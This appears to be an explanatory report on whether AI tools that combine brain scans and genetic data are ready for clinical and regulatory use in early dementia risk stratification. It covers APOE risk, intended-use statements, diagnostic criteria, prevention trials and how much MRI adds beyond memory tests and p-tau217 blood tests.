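# Regulatory and clinical readiness of AI tools for early dementia risk stratification

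## How Alzheimer's disease develops and what the AI tools measure

Alzheimer's disease is a slow degenerative brain disease and the most common cause of dementia, a decline in memory and thinking severe enough to end independent life. The protein amyloid collects in plaques between nerve cells, the protein tau forms tangles inside them, and over many years the cells lose their connections and die. *Lifetime risk and projected burden of dementia* (Fang et al., 2025) projects that new dementia cases in the United States will rise from about 514,000 in 2020 to about 1 million in 2060.

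Alzheimer's disease does much of its damage before anyone notices symptoms, so researchers have looked for ways to identify people at risk early. Some have built AI models that combine brain scans with genetic data to estimate who will develop dementia, in some cases while the person still thinks normally. This task is called risk stratification, which means sorting people into groups by their estimated chance of developing a disease within a stated time. How far a clinic can rely on such a model depends first on how the disease develops and what each of the model's inputs can show.

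### From normal thinking to dementia

The first stage, preclinical Alzheimer's disease, has no symptoms. Biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as amyloid on a brain scan) show changes in the brain, but the person is still cognitively unimpaired, meaning they score in the normal range on tests of memory and thinking. Specialists disagree about whether this stage counts as a diagnosis. The next stage is mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline in memory or thinking that does not yet prevent independent daily life. Doctors call it amnestic MCI when it mainly affects memory. Dementia begins when the person can no longer manage daily life independently.

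Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, and estimates of how many depend on the starting point. *Disease progression modelling from preclinical Alzheimer’s disease (AD) to AD dementia* fitted one curve to the cognitive scores of 436 people at different stages. It estimated about 7.8 years from preclinical disease to MCI and 15.2 years to dementia, though individuals vary widely around these typical values. The interval is longer when counted from the first abnormal amyloid reading, which a widely used model places about two decades before symptoms, according to *Contributions of the Alzheimer’s Disease Neuroimaging Initiative to advancing AD research*, a 2026 review by Veitch, Miller and colleagues.

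The review also describes a study of 90 people whose amyloid scans turned from negative to positive during follow-up. Their amyloid measures began to change about five years before the scans crossed the threshold for a positive result. The hippocampus, which memory depends on, started to shrink about a year after the first amyloid changes. Tau in the spinal fluid rose just before the threshold, and thinking began to decline soon after it. In the standard model, tau rises before the brain shrinks, so the order of events is not fully settled.

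Amyloid scans are positive in 10 to 40% of people with normal cognition, according to *Biomarker-Based Signature of Alzheimer’s Disease in Pre-MCI Individuals*, and many of these people will never develop dementia. One reason is that the disease develops slowly and older people often die of something else first. Hu (2025), in *Absolute risk of cognitive impairment by AD amyloid stages*, modelled the risk of cognitive impairment in 5,858 participants in a Mayo Clinic study, allowing for deaths from other causes. For a 65-year-old woman with a high amyloid level and APOE e4, the common gene variant with the largest effect on the risk of late-onset Alzheimer's, the estimated chance of impairment was 76% over her remaining lifetime but only 4% over the next ten years. For a similar woman of 85, the ten-year chance was 58%.

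People also differ in how much brain damage they can tolerate. When researchers staged participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research cohort, by both biology and symptoms, the two worsened together as expected in only about a third. Some of the others had milder symptoms than their scans suggested, which Veitch and colleagues attribute to resilience. Researchers usually use education as a proxy for resilience, and people with more education showed brain shrinkage a median of 1.9 years later. Others had worse symptoms than their scans suggested, often because they had a second disease, such as damage to small blood vessels. Most elderly people have more than one kind of brain pathology, which limits how accurate any forecast based on Alzheimer's markers alone can be.

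### What each input shows

Most of the models use structural MRI scans, from which software can measure the volume of the hippocampus and the thickness of the cortex. Low values for a person's age suggest that tissue has died. But the brain also shrinks in normal ageing, and by the time the loss is obvious, much molecular damage has usually occurred.

Positron emission tomography (PET) detects the proteins themselves. The patient receives an injection of a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to amyloid or tau, and the scanner maps where the tracer settles. Laboratories report amyloid on the Centiloid scale, where 0 is the average for healthy young adults and 100 is the average for people with mild Alzheimer's dementia. The 90-person study counted scans of 20 or above as positive. Tau PET adds information about how far the disease has spread. In a study of 1,325 people, cognitively unimpaired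 people with both proteins on their scans had a high risk of later decline (*Amyloid and tau PET-positive cognitively unimpaired individuals are at high risk*, 2022).

A blood test for p-tau217, a chemically altered form of tau, indirectly measures the same disease process, because p-tau217 levels rise as Alzheimer's pathology builds up in the brain. The test cannot show where in the brain the pathology lies, but it is far cheaper and easier to offer than PET.

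AI tools can also use genetic inputs, such as which forms of the APOE gene a person carries. Everyone inherits one copy of the gene from each parent, and it has three common forms: e2 lowers the risk of Alzheimer's, e3 is neutral and e4 raises it. A person can therefore carry zero, one or two copies of e4. *Now is the time* (Uhlmann, Chan and Goldman, 2026) reports that about 60% of people with Alzheimer's have at least one copy of e4, compared with 20 to 25% of the general population. Many people with e4 never develop the disease, which also occurs in many people who don't carry it.

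More than 80 other genes also affect the risk, most of them slightly. A polygenic risk score adds up many such small effects into a single number. The score tells much less than APOE does. In *Novel Plasma Proteins Associated With Alzheimer’s Disease Risk*, people in the top fifth of the score developed Alzheimer's at 1.83 times the rate of people in the bottom fifth. One copy of e4 multiplied the rate by 5.87 and two copies by 17.73, compared with none. (Researchers call such a ratio of rates a hazard ratio.)

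A person's genotype is fixed at conception, so it can show a lifelong tendency toward Alzheimer's disease but not whether the disease has started or how far it has advanced. The results of scans and blood tests change as the disease advances, so repeating the tests can show its progression. This is the argument for combining genetic data with scans or blood tests. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *R-GenIMA* that MRI captures the late consequences of the disease, genes capture susceptibility that was there from the start, and neither is enough alone.

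### How much APOE e4 raises the risk

The dementia risk associated with *APOE* depends heavily on age. *APOE-related risk of mild cognitive impairment and dementia for prevention trials* pools four cohorts to estimate the risk over the next five years, which is low for everyone in their sixties. Uhlmann and colleagues, who are genetic counsellors, give the combined risk of mild cognitive impairment and dementia by age 85. Fang and colleagues used data on about 15,000 Americans to estimate the lifetime risk of dementia from any cause, counted between the ages of 55 and 95. A summary from the US National Institutes of Health, *Risk and future burden of dementia in the United States* (2025), breaks these lifetime estimates down by genotype.

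| Outcome and period | No e4 copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia within 5 years, from age 60–64 | 0.16% | 0.65% | 2.9% |
| Dementia within 5 years, from age 65–69 | 0.45% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| MCI or dementia by age 85 | 10–15% | 20–25% | 30–55% |
| Dementia between 55 and 95 | 39% | 48% | almost 60% |

The lifetime figures are much higher than the others because most dementia develops very late in life. Across all genotypes, NIH gives a risk of 4% by age 75, 20% by 85 and 42% over a lifetime. The five-year figures for people with two copies of e4 are also uncertain. At ages 60 to 64, the estimate is based on about 200 people, and its confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 9%. For older people with two copies, ANA's *Who's Likely to Develop Alzheimer's, and When?* reports Danish data from over 100,000 people, in which women's ten-year risk of dementia rose from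 10% in their sixties to 38% at 80 and over. Most published estimates come from people of European ancestry, and e4 has a weaker effect in some other groups, such as the British South Asians in *The contribution of apolipoprotein E genetic variation to dementia risk*.

Relative risk compares the risk in two groups, while absolute risk is the chance that something happens to a person in one of them. Grøtting, Wolford and colleagues (2026), in *APOE genotype, cardiovascular risk, and incident dementia in the Norwegian HUNT study*, followed 22,108 people aged 50 or over for a median of 22 years. Dementia developed in 1,825 of the 6,902 people with at least one copy of e4 (26%) and in 1,590 of the 12,442 people with two copies of e3 (13%). The relative risk is about 2, meaning that e4 carriers were about twice as likely to develop dementia. In absolute terms, there were about 14 extra cases for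 every 100 carriers. Nearly three quarters of the carriers had no recorded dementia by the end, though some had died first.

The ratio also changes with age. In the table, two copies of e4 multiply the five-year risk by about 18 for people in their early sixties, when almost nobody develops dementia, but multiply the lifetime risk by only about 1.5. If a tool reported "eighteen times the risk" to a 62-year-old woman with two copies, the number would be accurate but badly misleading, because about 97 in 100 people in her position will not develop dementia in the next five years.

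### How an imaging-genetics model works

An imaging-genetics model takes brain images and genetic data from the same person as input. Zhao and colleagues' R-GenIMA is a recent example, and most other models follow similar steps.

1. Divide the scan into regions. Standard software matches the MRI scan to an atlas of the brain and labels each part. Zhao and colleagues cut out 109 regions and resized each to a cube of the same dimensions. A neural network then turned each cube into a list of 768 numbers describing its shape and texture.
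2. Encode the variants. The team began with about 76,000 genetic variants and dropped those that were rare or that failed quality checks, which left 1,079 variants in 105 genes that earlier research had tied to Alzheimer's. They wrote each person's variants out as text. Simpler models just enter the number of copies, 0, 1 or 2, for each variant.
3. Combine the two. R-GenIMA feeds the text and the region data together into a large language model, which learns how much weight to give each variant and each region in the light of the others. Many earlier models ran the scan and the genes through separate networks and joined the results at the end. Zhao and colleagues argue that this loses track of where in the brain a change lies.
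4. Produce an answer. R-GenIMA returns one of four labels: normal cognition, subjective memory concerns (the person worries about memory but tests normally), MCI or Alzheimer's disease. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its labels match the recorded diagnoses as closely as possible.

R-GenIMA's labels describe a person's current stage. ADNI's clinicians assigned those stages using memory tests, short cognitive examinations and an assessment of daily functioning. The model therefore uses a scan and a genetic profile to identify a stage that a clinician can establish in an ordinary appointment. This can help researchers learn which brain regions and genes are associated with each stage. The model does not predict what will happen to a person with normal thinking, although *R-GenIMA* presents the work as a foundation for earlier risk stratification.

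Predicting a future event takes different data. Developers need people who did not have the condition at the start, a stated period such as five years, and a record of who developed it in that time. The network can be identical, since its training labels determine which task it learns. Developers also have to account for the many older people who die before they develop the condition. In *Lifetime risk of incident dementia and incident mild cognitive impairment*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed about 4,700 older Americans without dementia at enrolment. Of these, 1,339 developed dementia and 1,495 died without it. A method that treats those who died as if they might still develop dementia will overstate everyone's risk.

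ADNI supplied the data for R-GenIMA, as it has for most models of this type. It began in 2004 to find and validate biomarkers for Alzheimer's, and has since collected repeated scans, cognitive tests, spinal fluid, genetic data and some autopsies from more than 2,400 participants. Its data are open to qualified researchers. Veitch and colleagues count more than 26,000 investigators in 169 countries who have used the database, and over 7,000 publications. ADNI is one of the few large studies with both MRI scans and detailed genetic data on the same people, which largely explains why model builders keep using it. However, its volunteers are mostly white and well educated.

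### Measurement, prediction and benefit

Any test of this kind, with or without AI, must meet three separate requirements. Its results must match what is in the brain or the genome and stay the same when the test is repeated. Its predictions must be accurate, so that about 20% of the people it places at 20% risk go on to develop the disease. Finally, patients who take the test must end up better off than they would have been without it. Evidence of this benefit is called clinical utility.

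Blood p-tau217 accurately reflects early Alzheimer's pathology in people without symptoms, and there is now fairly good evidence that it predicts cognitive impairment. Neuroscience News' *Blood Test Accurately Predicts Five-Year Alzheimer’s Risk* reports that Rachel Buckley, Reisa Sperling and colleagues pooled six cohorts with 2,684 cognitively unimpaired older adults, of whom 478 progressed to cognitive impairment. The five-year risk was 24% for people with high levels and 38% for those with very high levels. The cohorts were selected volunteers, so the figures may not hold in the general population. Sperling still does not recommend the available blood tests for people without symptoms, because no treatment yet changes the course of the disease at that stage and her advice to exercise, eat well and sleep properly would be the same whatever the result.

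## Defining who is tested and what the result is for

Reisa Sperling does not recommend blood tests for people without symptoms, but her team used one to find such people for a drug trial. These positions are compatible because a result that would not change a patient's care can still help researchers choose trial participants. Before collecting evidence, the manufacturer of a risk tool has to state the tool's intended use: whom it is for, what it measures, what the result is for and who acts on it.

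### Why the intended use comes first

Regulators judge a tool's evidence against its intended use, so the intended-use statement determines whom the developer has to study. Good results in memory-clinic patients do not show that a tool works in healthy 60-year-olds, because a test that is reliable in one group can be unreliable in another. The table shows the results of using an amyloid test on 1,000 clinic patients and 1,000 people without symptoms. It assumes that the test detects 90% of people who have amyloid and correctly clears 90% of those who do not, and that half of the clinic patients and a tenth of the people without symptoms have amyloid.

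| Group of 1,000 | Have amyloid | Correct positives | False positives | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-clinic patients | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| People without symptoms | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

In the clinic, nine out of ten positive results are right. Among people without symptoms, half are wrong.

Age has a similar effect. Eli Lilly measured p-tau217 in the blood of about 57,000 people for TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, its prevention trial of the anti-amyloid drug donanemab. *Donanemab in preclinical Alzheimer's disease* (Yaari, Holdridge and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4.5% of those aged 55 to 59 were above the trial's cut-off, and 16.7% of those aged 75 to 79. Lilly stopped screening people under 65 after a year because so few qualified. A developer who writes "adults over 55" into an intended use is therefore promising accuracy in some groups where true positives are rare.

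The purpose also determines which mistakes matter most, and the harm they could cause determines the regulatory class. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. The EU's medical device regulation ranks software by how much harm a wrong decision based on it could do. Software that measures the hippocampus for a radiologist will usually rank lower than software that gives a healthy person a forecast of dementia.

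The FDA can also infer a tool's intended use from its advertising. If a company labels its tool for people with memory complaints but markets it to healthy people worried about a parent's dementia, the FDA may evaluate it as a tool for healthy people. BrainSee, the first prognostic tool of this kind that the FDA authorised, is for people with amnestic MCI, so its authorisation does not cover people with normal cognition.

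### Three possible intended uses

A manufacturer of an imaging-genetics model could draft its intended use in at least three ways:

- Trial selection: the software estimates, from an MRI scan and a genetic profile, the probability that a cognitively unimpaired adult aged 55 to 80 has amyloid in the brain. Research staff use the estimate to decide whom to invite for a confirmatory test in a prevention trial. Doctors should not use it in patient care.
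- Memory-clinic triage: the software estimates the same probability in adults aged 55 or over with memory complaints. A specialist uses it, with the clinical examination, to decide who needs a p-tau217 blood test or an amyloid PET scan. The estimate is not a diagnosis.
- Risk disclosure: the software estimates the chance that a cognitively unimpaired adult aged 60 to 80 will develop MCI or dementia within five years. A doctor explains the estimate to the person, with genetic counselling before and after.

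In trial selection, the consequences of a false positive depend on whether another test follows. Sperling's trial, AHEAD 3-45, tests the drug lecanemab. Its staff ran a blood test and then confirmed amyloid with PET, so a false positive on the blood test led to one unnecessary scan. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reports that about 60% of the people scanned after a positive blood test qualified, compared with 25% when researchers scanned without a blood test first. The yield over the whole trial was lower than 60%, at 1,621 participants from 4,443 scans.

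Lilly used no confirmatory scan, so people with false positives could enter TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3. They would risk the drug's side effects, which can be serious, with no amyloid for it to remove, and would dilute any benefit the trial could measure. In an earlier trial of people with symptoms, 24% of those on donanemab had brain swelling on their scans, and about 6% had symptoms from it, according to *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*. The swelling occurred in 40.6% of people with two copies of APOE e4 and 15.7% of people with none. Those participants all had amyloid, so the rates may differ in people without it. Lilly set its p-tau217 cut-off to make positive results as trustworthy as possible.

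A false negative in trial screening mostly affects the sponsor, which has to screen more people to fill the trial, though the person also loses a chance to take part. If false negatives were more common in one group, that group would also be underrepresented in the evidence. In Lilly's trial, 93.4% of Black people who took the blood test fell below the cut-off, compared with 89.1% of white people, and 93% of the final participants were white. The difference in test results may partly reflect lower amyloid levels, since minority volunteers for AHEAD 3-45 were also more likely to have negative scans.

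In AHEAD 3-45, two blood measurements combined with age and APOE genotype identified people with amyloid with an AUC of 0.95. (The AUC is the chance that a test scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) The developer of an imaging-genetics model would have to show what an MRI scan and a wider genetic profile add to these measures.

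In memory-clinic triage, by contrast, a tool has to miss very few cases, even if it raises many false alarms. A false positive costs money and causes some worry, but a follow-up blood test or PET scan corrects it. A false negative may end the investigation, and a person whose MCI is due to Alzheimer's could then miss the period when treatment is possible, because doctors can prescribe the current drugs only in the early symptomatic stages.

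The Alzheimer's Association applied this reasoning to blood tests in a 2025 guideline for specialist clinics. A test used for triage should detect at least 90% of people with amyloid and correctly clear at least 75% of those without it. To replace PET, it should reach 90% on both. If half of 1,000 patients had amyloid, a test that just met the triage standard would send 575 on for confirmation and spare 425, including 50 with amyloid. Few clinics would order an MRI scan and a genetic profile just to avoid a cheap blood test. An AI tool that needs both would more plausibly help decide who gets PET, in clinics that have already scanned the patient for other reasons.

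Risk disclosure is the hardest use to support, because no follow-up test can immediately show whether a five-year forecast is right. The meaning of a false positive is also unclear. About three quarters of the people with high p-tau217 in the pooled cohorts did not become impaired within five years, which is consistent with their estimated risk of 24%. The developer has to show good calibration, which takes years of follow-up in people who started out healthy.

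People who receive a high estimate and never develop dementia may worry for years, retire early or pay for scans and unproven treatments. A low estimate may lead someone to dismiss early symptoms or put off making a will. Because the estimate draws on inherited variants, it may also affect relatives who never agreed to a test.

### Disease or risk

Labelling also depends on what a positive result means in a person without symptoms, and specialists disagree about this. The Alzheimer's Association's current criteria, *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Clifford Jack and colleagues, 2024), define the disease by its biology. One abnormal result on an accurate test for amyloid or p-tau217 is enough for the diagnosis, even if the person's memory is normal. Under these criteria, a 70-year-old with a positive amyloid scan and no symptoms has Alzheimer's disease at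 clinical stage 1. MCI is stage 3, and dementia covers stages 4 to 6.

*Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, published the same year by Bruno Dubois and colleagues, gives the view of the International Working Group, another panel of specialists. The group reserves the diagnosis for people who have both positive biomarkers and the characteristic symptoms, so it would describe the same 70-year-old as at risk. It makes an exception for a small number of people whose lifetime risk is very high, such as those with rare mutations that almost always cause the disease, and calls their condition presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease.

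Jack and colleagues argue that Alzheimer's disease is a process in the brain, and that symptoms are a late and unreliable sign of it. In earlier studies, between 10 and 30% of people whom doctors had diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia turned out at autopsy not to have the disease. Doctors already diagnose type 2 diabetes and many cancers before the patient notices anything. On this view, defining Alzheimer's by its symptoms would make it difficult even to describe whom a preventive drug treats.

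Dubois and colleagues reply that most people with positive biomarkers and normal thinking will never develop symptoms. Telling them they have Alzheimer's disease could cause distress and stigma without any medical benefit. The comparison with diabetes is limited because doctors can offer people with early diabetes a proven treatment.

The evidence does not settle the matter, because the answer depends on the person and the length of time considered. The 65-year-old woman with high amyloid and APOE e4 in the Mayo Clinic data would probably become impaired eventually, but very probably not within ten years. Her lifetime risk supports treating her condition as a disease, though her ten-year risk is a reason for caution about telling her so. People with less amyloid and no e4 have a much lower risk than she does, and Dubois and colleagues' argument applies best to them.

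Under the Association's definition, a manufacturer could label an accurate amyloid test as an aid to diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in people without symptoms, and the main evidence would be agreement with PET or autopsy. Under the Working Group's definition, the label could claim only that the test identifies people at raised risk, and the manufacturer would have to follow those people to see who developed symptoms.

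A model that uses only MRI and genetic data could not diagnose the disease under either definition. Jack and colleagues class brain shrinkage as a non-specific marker, and genetic variants indicate only susceptibility. The safest label for the model's output is therefore an estimated probability, either of having amyloid or of becoming impaired within a stated time.

### What current guidance recommends

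The two groups agree more about practice than about definitions. Jack and colleagues recommend against testing cognitively unimpaired people outside research, because no treatment is approved for them. In its 2021 recommendations, the Working Group also discouraged routine biomarker testing of these people. The Alzheimer's Association's 2025 blood-test guideline applies only to people with measurable cognitive impairment who are under specialist care.

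Similarly, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised doctors in 2015 not to order APOE tests to predict Alzheimer's disease. APOE testing has since become common for estimating the risk of brain swelling before anti-amyloid treatment. A clinic may therefore already have the APOE genotype of a patient with symptoms, but it would rarely have one for a healthy person.

Bodies that advise on population screening are also unconvinced. In 2020 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening people aged 65 and over for cognitive impairment. It was assessing short memory tests, which are cheaper and simpler than scans. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend population screening for dementia.

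The same limits apply to test makers. Lilly (2026) announced data in which p-tau217 blood tests were about as good as amyloid PET at confirming Alzheimer's pathology in cognitively unimpaired people, but noted that neither test is currently indicated for this group. Doctors can still order a test outside its indication, so these limits restrict what a company may claim more than what patients may ask for.

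### Whether drugs can help before symptoms

Lilly's donanemab and Eisai's lecanemab clear amyloid from the brain, and both are approved only for people with MCI or mild dementia. The case for treating earlier is based on trials in people who already have symptoms. In one of these trials, donanemab worked better in participants with less tau, which Yaari and colleagues took as a sign that starting sooner might bring more benefit.

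Direct tests have so far been disappointing. In the A4 trial, 1,169 cognitively unimpaired people with amyloid received either solanezumab, an older antibody, or a placebo for 240 weeks, and the drug did not slow their decline. Gantenerumab, another antibody, may have helped people with inherited mutations who had no symptoms at the start, but researchers have not confirmed this. Two larger trials are now testing the newer drugs.

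| | TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 | AHEAD 3-45 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Donanemab | Lecanemab |
| How participants qualified | p-tau217 blood test | Blood test, then amyloid PET |
| People screened | 63,124 | 20,721 |
| People enrolled | 2,196 | 1,621 |
| Treatment | Nine monthly infusions | Infusions every two or four weeks for about four years |
| Main outcome | Time to lasting clinical worsening | Cognitive scores or amyloid on PET |
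| Planned end of data collection for the main outcome | November 2027 | December 2028 |

TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 compares how long people on donanemab and on placebo take to worsen on the Clinical Dementia Rating, a scale of memory and daily functioning. The worsening has to appear at two consecutive six-monthly assessments. Lilly will follow participants until 350 have worsened, so the end date depends on how quickly that happens. A registry entry updated in January 2026, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, gives November 2027 as the end date.

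The trial's results may be harder to interpret than its size suggests. Before their first infusion, which came an average of 68 days after random assignment, 499 people dropped out. Because Lilly screened people's thinking by telephone, about a third of the participants with a baseline rating scored 0.5, a level often considered mild cognitive impairment. If donanemab works, regulators will want to know whether people with normal ratings also benefited.

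AHEAD 3-45 is two trials run together. A45 has 1,173 people with more than 40 Centiloids of amyloid and measures their scores on a set of memory and thinking tests. A3 has 448 people with 20 to 40 Centiloids, and its main outcome is how much amyloid builds up on PET. A clear success in A3 would therefore not show that treating people at that earlier point protects their thinking. The planned end date is 21 December 2028, according to the registry record as Syfrah reproduces it.

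Neither trial has an efficacy result yet. Eisai's (2026) July updates from AHEAD 3-45 covered only participant retention and engagement. In September, Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) reported that TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 was still investigating whether early detection will allow doctors to delay the disease. Lilly has also begun testing a successor drug, remternetug, which patients inject under the skin. That trial aimed to recruit 1,200 people with preclinical disease or MCI.

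If either large trial succeeds, finding people with preclinical disease would become more useful. This would not necessarily create a role for imaging-genetics models, because the trials chose participants by blood tests and PET, and doctors would probably choose patients the same way. A model could still help decide whom to send for those tests if it did this better than age, family history and APOE genotype.

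### Whether lifestyle programmes can help

Exercise and diet don't need drug approval, so a risk estimate could in principle be useful now if it led people to a programme that worked. The largest US test of such a programme is US POINTER, which Laura Baker and colleagues reported in *Structured vs Self-Guided Multidomain Lifestyle Interventions for Global Cognitive Function* (2025). They enrolled 2,111 people aged 60 to 79 who were inactive, ate poorly and had other risk factors, such as a family history of memory problems. Over two years, one group attended 38 meetings and had prescribed exercise, a healthy diet, computer-based cognitive training and regular health checks. The other attended six meetings and chose its own lifestyle changes.

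Thinking scores improved in both groups, by 0.243 standard deviations a year in the structured programme and 0.213 in the self-guided one. The difference of 0.029 was statistically significant but very small. The trial did not measure whether fewer people developed dementia. Some of the improvement may come from practice at the tests, but the trial had no group without a programme to show how much.

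Baker and colleagues' trial gives little support for using a genetic result to decide who should take part. They chose participants by ordinary risk factors, without amyloid tests, and the structured programme's advantage was about the same in people with and without APOE e4. The advantage was larger in people who started with lower cognitive scores, and a short test can identify them.

### The case for knowing earlier

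Jack's group at the Mayo Clinic built a model that uses amyloid PET and other factors to estimate a person's risk of impairment. He thinks it should not be used clinically until a treatment for preclinical disease is approved, even though he led the work on the criteria that count people at the preclinical stage as having the disease.

In an Alzheimer's Association survey cited by Lilly, nearly four in five Americans said they would want to know they had Alzheimer's disease before symptoms began, or before symptoms interfered with daily life. Because that wording also covers people who already have mild symptoms, the figure probably overstates the demand for testing healthy people. Lilly sells an Alzheimer's drug and would gain from earlier testing.

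The strongest practical reason to estimate a person's dementia risk is planning. A person who expects to lose the ability to make decisions can choose someone to act for them, arrange their finances and discuss care with their family while they are still able to. A high estimate might also lead to regular memory checks, so that treatment could start soon after mild cognitive impairment appeared. But most of this planning is sensible for anyone over 65, and a five-year estimate is often too imprecise to change when someone should do it.

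Access to trials is a weaker reason at present. AHEAD 3-45 and TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 have stopped recruiting, and trial staff tested volunteers' blood, so volunteers did not need a result beforehand. Participants do get some benefits that ordinary patients would not. Those in AHEAD 3-45 who develop MCI or mild dementia can move early to an extension in which everyone receives lecanemab. Those in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 could learn their APOE genotype from a genetic counsellor.

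Researchers have studied how people react emotionally to learning their genetic risk, but a manufacturer that wanted to sell a risk-disclosure tool before a drug for preclinical disease was available would need other evidence too. It could randomly assign people to receive their risk estimate or not, then compare how many had appointed someone to make decisions on their behalf, how soon those who developed MCI saw a specialist, and how many had paid for unnecessary scans.

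## Showing that scans and genes add to simpler tests

A doctor can already estimate someone's risk of dementia without a scan or an AI model. Age, sex and a short memory test cost almost nothing to collect, an APOE genotype requires one sample, and a p-tau217 blood test gives much of the same information as an amyloid PET scan. A clinic considering an imaging-genetics model should first ask how much better it predicts dementia than these measures combined, in the same people. Developers often compare a model with age and sex alone, which are easier to beat.

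### What a higher AUC is worth

Most studies measure prediction by the AUC. Studies that follow people over time often use the similar C-index, which is the share of pairs of people in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who developed the condition first. Both use the same scale and measure how well a model ranks people by risk, which statisticians call discrimination.

Suppose a model built from simple measures has an AUC of 0.80, and adding a scan raises it to 0.82. A clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom will develop dementia, and sets each model's cut-off so that it wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the results are as follows.

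| | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Future cases flagged, out of 100 | 64 | 67 |
| Future cases missed | 36 | 33 |
| Others wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 180 | 180 |

The clinic would have to scan 1,000 people to find three or four more future cases, and nearly three quarters of the people it flagged would still be false alarms. By the same calculation, a rise from 0.68 to 0.91 would increase the number of cases found from 43 to 85, which could change how a clinic works.

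In a large enough study, even a tiny improvement is statistically significant, so significance alone does not show that the improvement is useful. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people by risk, so a model can have a high AUC and still predict twice the true risk for everyone. Calibration and net benefit, which weighs the good done by decisions based on the model against the harm, need separate tests.

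### What an MRI scan adds to memory tests and p-tau217

The most direct comparison comes from two Swedish memory-clinic cohorts. In *The Role of Clinical, Plasma, and Imaging Biomarkers in Assessing Future Dementia*, Rivera Sánchez, Mastenbroek and colleagues (2026) followed 469 people, aged 69 on average, with subjective cognitive decline, which means they had noticed a decline in their thinking but tested normally. During follow-up, 84 developed dementia, after four years on average, and 56 of these had Alzheimer's dementia. The team added measures to a statistical model one group at a time and recorded the C-index at each step.

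| Measures in the model | Alzheimer's dementia | Any dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and education | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Plus memory and attention tests | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Plus blood p-tau217 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Plus APOE e4 and MRI measures | 0.92 | 0.89 |

For Alzheimer's dementia, nearly all of the gain came from the memory and attention tests and the blood test. Adding APOE e4 carrier status raised the C-index from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding MRI measures then raised it to 0.92. In the clinic of 1,000 people, adding MRI would find about two more future cases. When the team repeatedly fitted the models on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, the C-index was 0.91 with MRI and 0.89 without it, and the ranges overlapped almost completely.

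MRI was more useful for predicting other kinds of dementia, such as vascular and Lewy body dementia, which made up a third of the cases. Brain shrinkage and poor test scores significantly predicted these, but p-tau217 and APOE e4 did not. A manufacturer therefore has a better argument for including a scan if the tool's intended use covers dementia of any cause. But the evidence comes from only 28 people with other dementias, and the team had no second cohort to check the models in.

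The blood test also contributed much of the predictive accuracy in a smaller study, *Individualized prediction of clinical progression to dementia using plasma biomarkers*, in which 77 of 197 people with MCI developed dementia. Adding p-tau217 to age, sex and a short cognitive test raised the C-index by 0.12, to 0.75. Over periods longer than about three and a half years, GFAP, another blood protein, predicted dementia more accurately than p-tau217.

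*Mild cognitive impairment-to-Alzheimer's dementia progression risk* describes the Interceptor project, which followed 351 people with MCI for three years. The C-index rose from 0.72 to 0.82 when researchers added detailed memory testing and biomarkers, including a PET scan of the brain's sugar use, to the clinical data. Because they added the memory tests and biomarkers together, the increase doesn't show how much each contributed. A buyer who sees a gain like this in a sales presentation should ask for the C-index after each addition.

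### Whether AI gets more out of the same scan

The Swedish team used standard MRI measurements, hippocampal volume and cortical thickness. A neural network may find patterns that these measurements miss, and brain age is one way to test this. Software learns to estimate age from many people's scans, and the difference between a patient's estimated and real age serves as a sign of brain health. A 60-year-old whose scan resembles that of a typical 67-year-old has a difference of plus seven years.

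*Comparison of Brain Age With Standard MRI Assessment for Dementia Risk Stratification* (De Vries, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) tested what brain age adds to the scores that radiologists already give for shrinkage and white matter damage, which is a demanding and realistic comparison. The study followed 799 patients at an Amsterdam memory clinic, 412 with subjective cognitive decline and 387 with MCI. Over a median of 3.2 years, 235 developed dementia. The table gives the C-index before and after adding brain age from BrainageR, an open-source program.

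| What the model already included | Subjective decline | MCI |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and a short cognitive test | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.59 |
| Plus radiologists' ratings | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.63 |
| Plus amyloid status | 0.84 to 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.69 |

In people with subjective decline, brain age helped a little until the doctor knew whether the patient had amyloid. After that, it still improved the model's statistical fit (p = 0.018) but not the ranking. In MCI, it added nothing to the ratings. The commercial program cNeuro, which uses a neural network trained on 7,578 scans, produced stronger associations with dementia, including a small one in MCI. An employee of the company that makes cNeuro co-wrote the study.

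The team also looked for the brain-age difference that best separated people with subjective decline who developed dementia from those who did not. Among people below this cut-off, 99% were still free of dementia after two years and 91% after ten. Only 39 of the 412 people developed dementia during follow-up, though, so a doctor who reassured everyone would also have been right about nine times in ten. Among people above the cut-off, between 5% and 31% had dementia, depending on how many years had passed. BrainageR's estimates were also off by 6.6 years on average, a large error for a measure in which a few years matter.

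Brain age reduces a scan to one number, so a network trained directly to predict dementia might do better. Its developer would still need to show that it improves on predictions from the radiologist's ratings and amyloid status.

### Predicting impairment in people without symptoms

Blood tests detected amyloid with an AUC of 0.95 in AHEAD 3-45, but they are much worse at predicting who will become impaired, because many people with amyloid stay well for years or for life.

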